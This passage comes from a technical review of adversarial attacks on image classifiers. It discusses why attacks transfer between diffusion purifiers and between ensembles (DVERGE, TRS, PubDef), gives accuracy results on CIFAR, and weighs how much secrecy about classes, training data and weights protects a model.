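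Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that defences built for the same purpose have similar weaknesses. Two purifiers may work very differently and still fail to clean the same parts of a picture. If so, a secret defence gives less protection when a similar one is public. Switching at random between several purifiers may not help, since one perturbation could get past them all.

However, all of the purifiers protected the same classifier, and the attack had full access to it. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer, since attacks prepared with simple smoothing succeeded in only 7% to 16% of cases against four of the diffusion purifiers. This is good evidence that the purifiers' own weaknesses matter, but it doesn't show how often the attack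 would work on an unknown classifier.

The evidence suggests that shared weaknesses are less serious in adversarially trained networks. Attacks transferred between these networks more easily than from ordinary networks to them, but still caused errors in only 5.8% of cases on average. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", therefore describes purifiers much better than adversarially trained classifiers.

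These attacks were untargeted and used a quarter of the usual perturbation budget for generators. A generator trained without accounting for purification might fail against a diffusion purifier, as the simpler attack did, or its larger budget might let it succeed. A defender who relies on purification should test it against attacks designed to overcome it.

### Ensembles with different weaknesses

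If attacks transfer because networks share features, a defender could combine networks that share fewer of them. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, so a perturbation has to influence enough of the networks to change the result. DVERGE (2020) trains each member to resist perturbations based on the fragile features of the others. TRS (2021) penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions and smooths their losses.

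Sitawarin and colleagues combined both methods with adversarial training and tested them against transfer attacks from public models. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures, then the accuracy under the strongest attack:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% / 59.6% | 6.3% / 2.1% |
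| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the TRS and DVERGE ensembles both did worse under attack than a single adversarially trained network. TRS did better on CIFAR-100, though with lower accuracy on unaltered images. DVERGE was designed for CIFAR-10, and its training failed on CIFAR-100.

Ensemble members trained to differ from one another may still resemble the attacker's surrogate. A generator may find a pattern that affects most of them through features they still share after training. PubDef instead trains on attacks from likely surrogates, which may be why it did much better.

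Ensembles also need more computation, since every member has to process every picture. Training DVERGE or TRS on ImageNet with adversarial training took too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues, so we can learn little from these results about the generators, which researchers test mostly on ImageNet. Diversity may still be worth pursuing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend that designers try to give future defences different weaknesses, as well as making each one stronger.

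### Keeping the classes or the training data secret

Keeping the class list secret is a good defence against a label-conditioned generator, which can only target classes whose labels it was trained on. It is a weaker defence against GAKer or CD-MTA, because the attacker can supply a photograph of the target class without knowing its name or index in the victim model. The attacker still has to guess that the victim has a class for such pictures, but the system's purpose often makes this obvious.

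Keeping the training data secret has a similar limitation, because the attacker's photograph doesn't have to come from that data. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that owners who trust in secrecy may choose weaker defences to avoid losing accuracy.

Their warning is reasonable, but secrecy still makes the attack harder. CD-MTA reached its target less often on bird, aircraft and car classifiers, whose training data it had never used and which had no special defences, than on unknown ImageNet classes. Secrecy and adversarial training might work well together, but Gonçalves and colleagues tested their robust networks only on ImageNet.

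Limits on queries don't replace either measure. Returning only a label, restricting the number of requests and watching for suspicious patterns all hinder attackers who learn by repeatedly testing the victim model, but an attacker can train a generator entirely on a surrogate and send the victim a single finished image. Keeping the victim's weights secret is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to rely on transfer.
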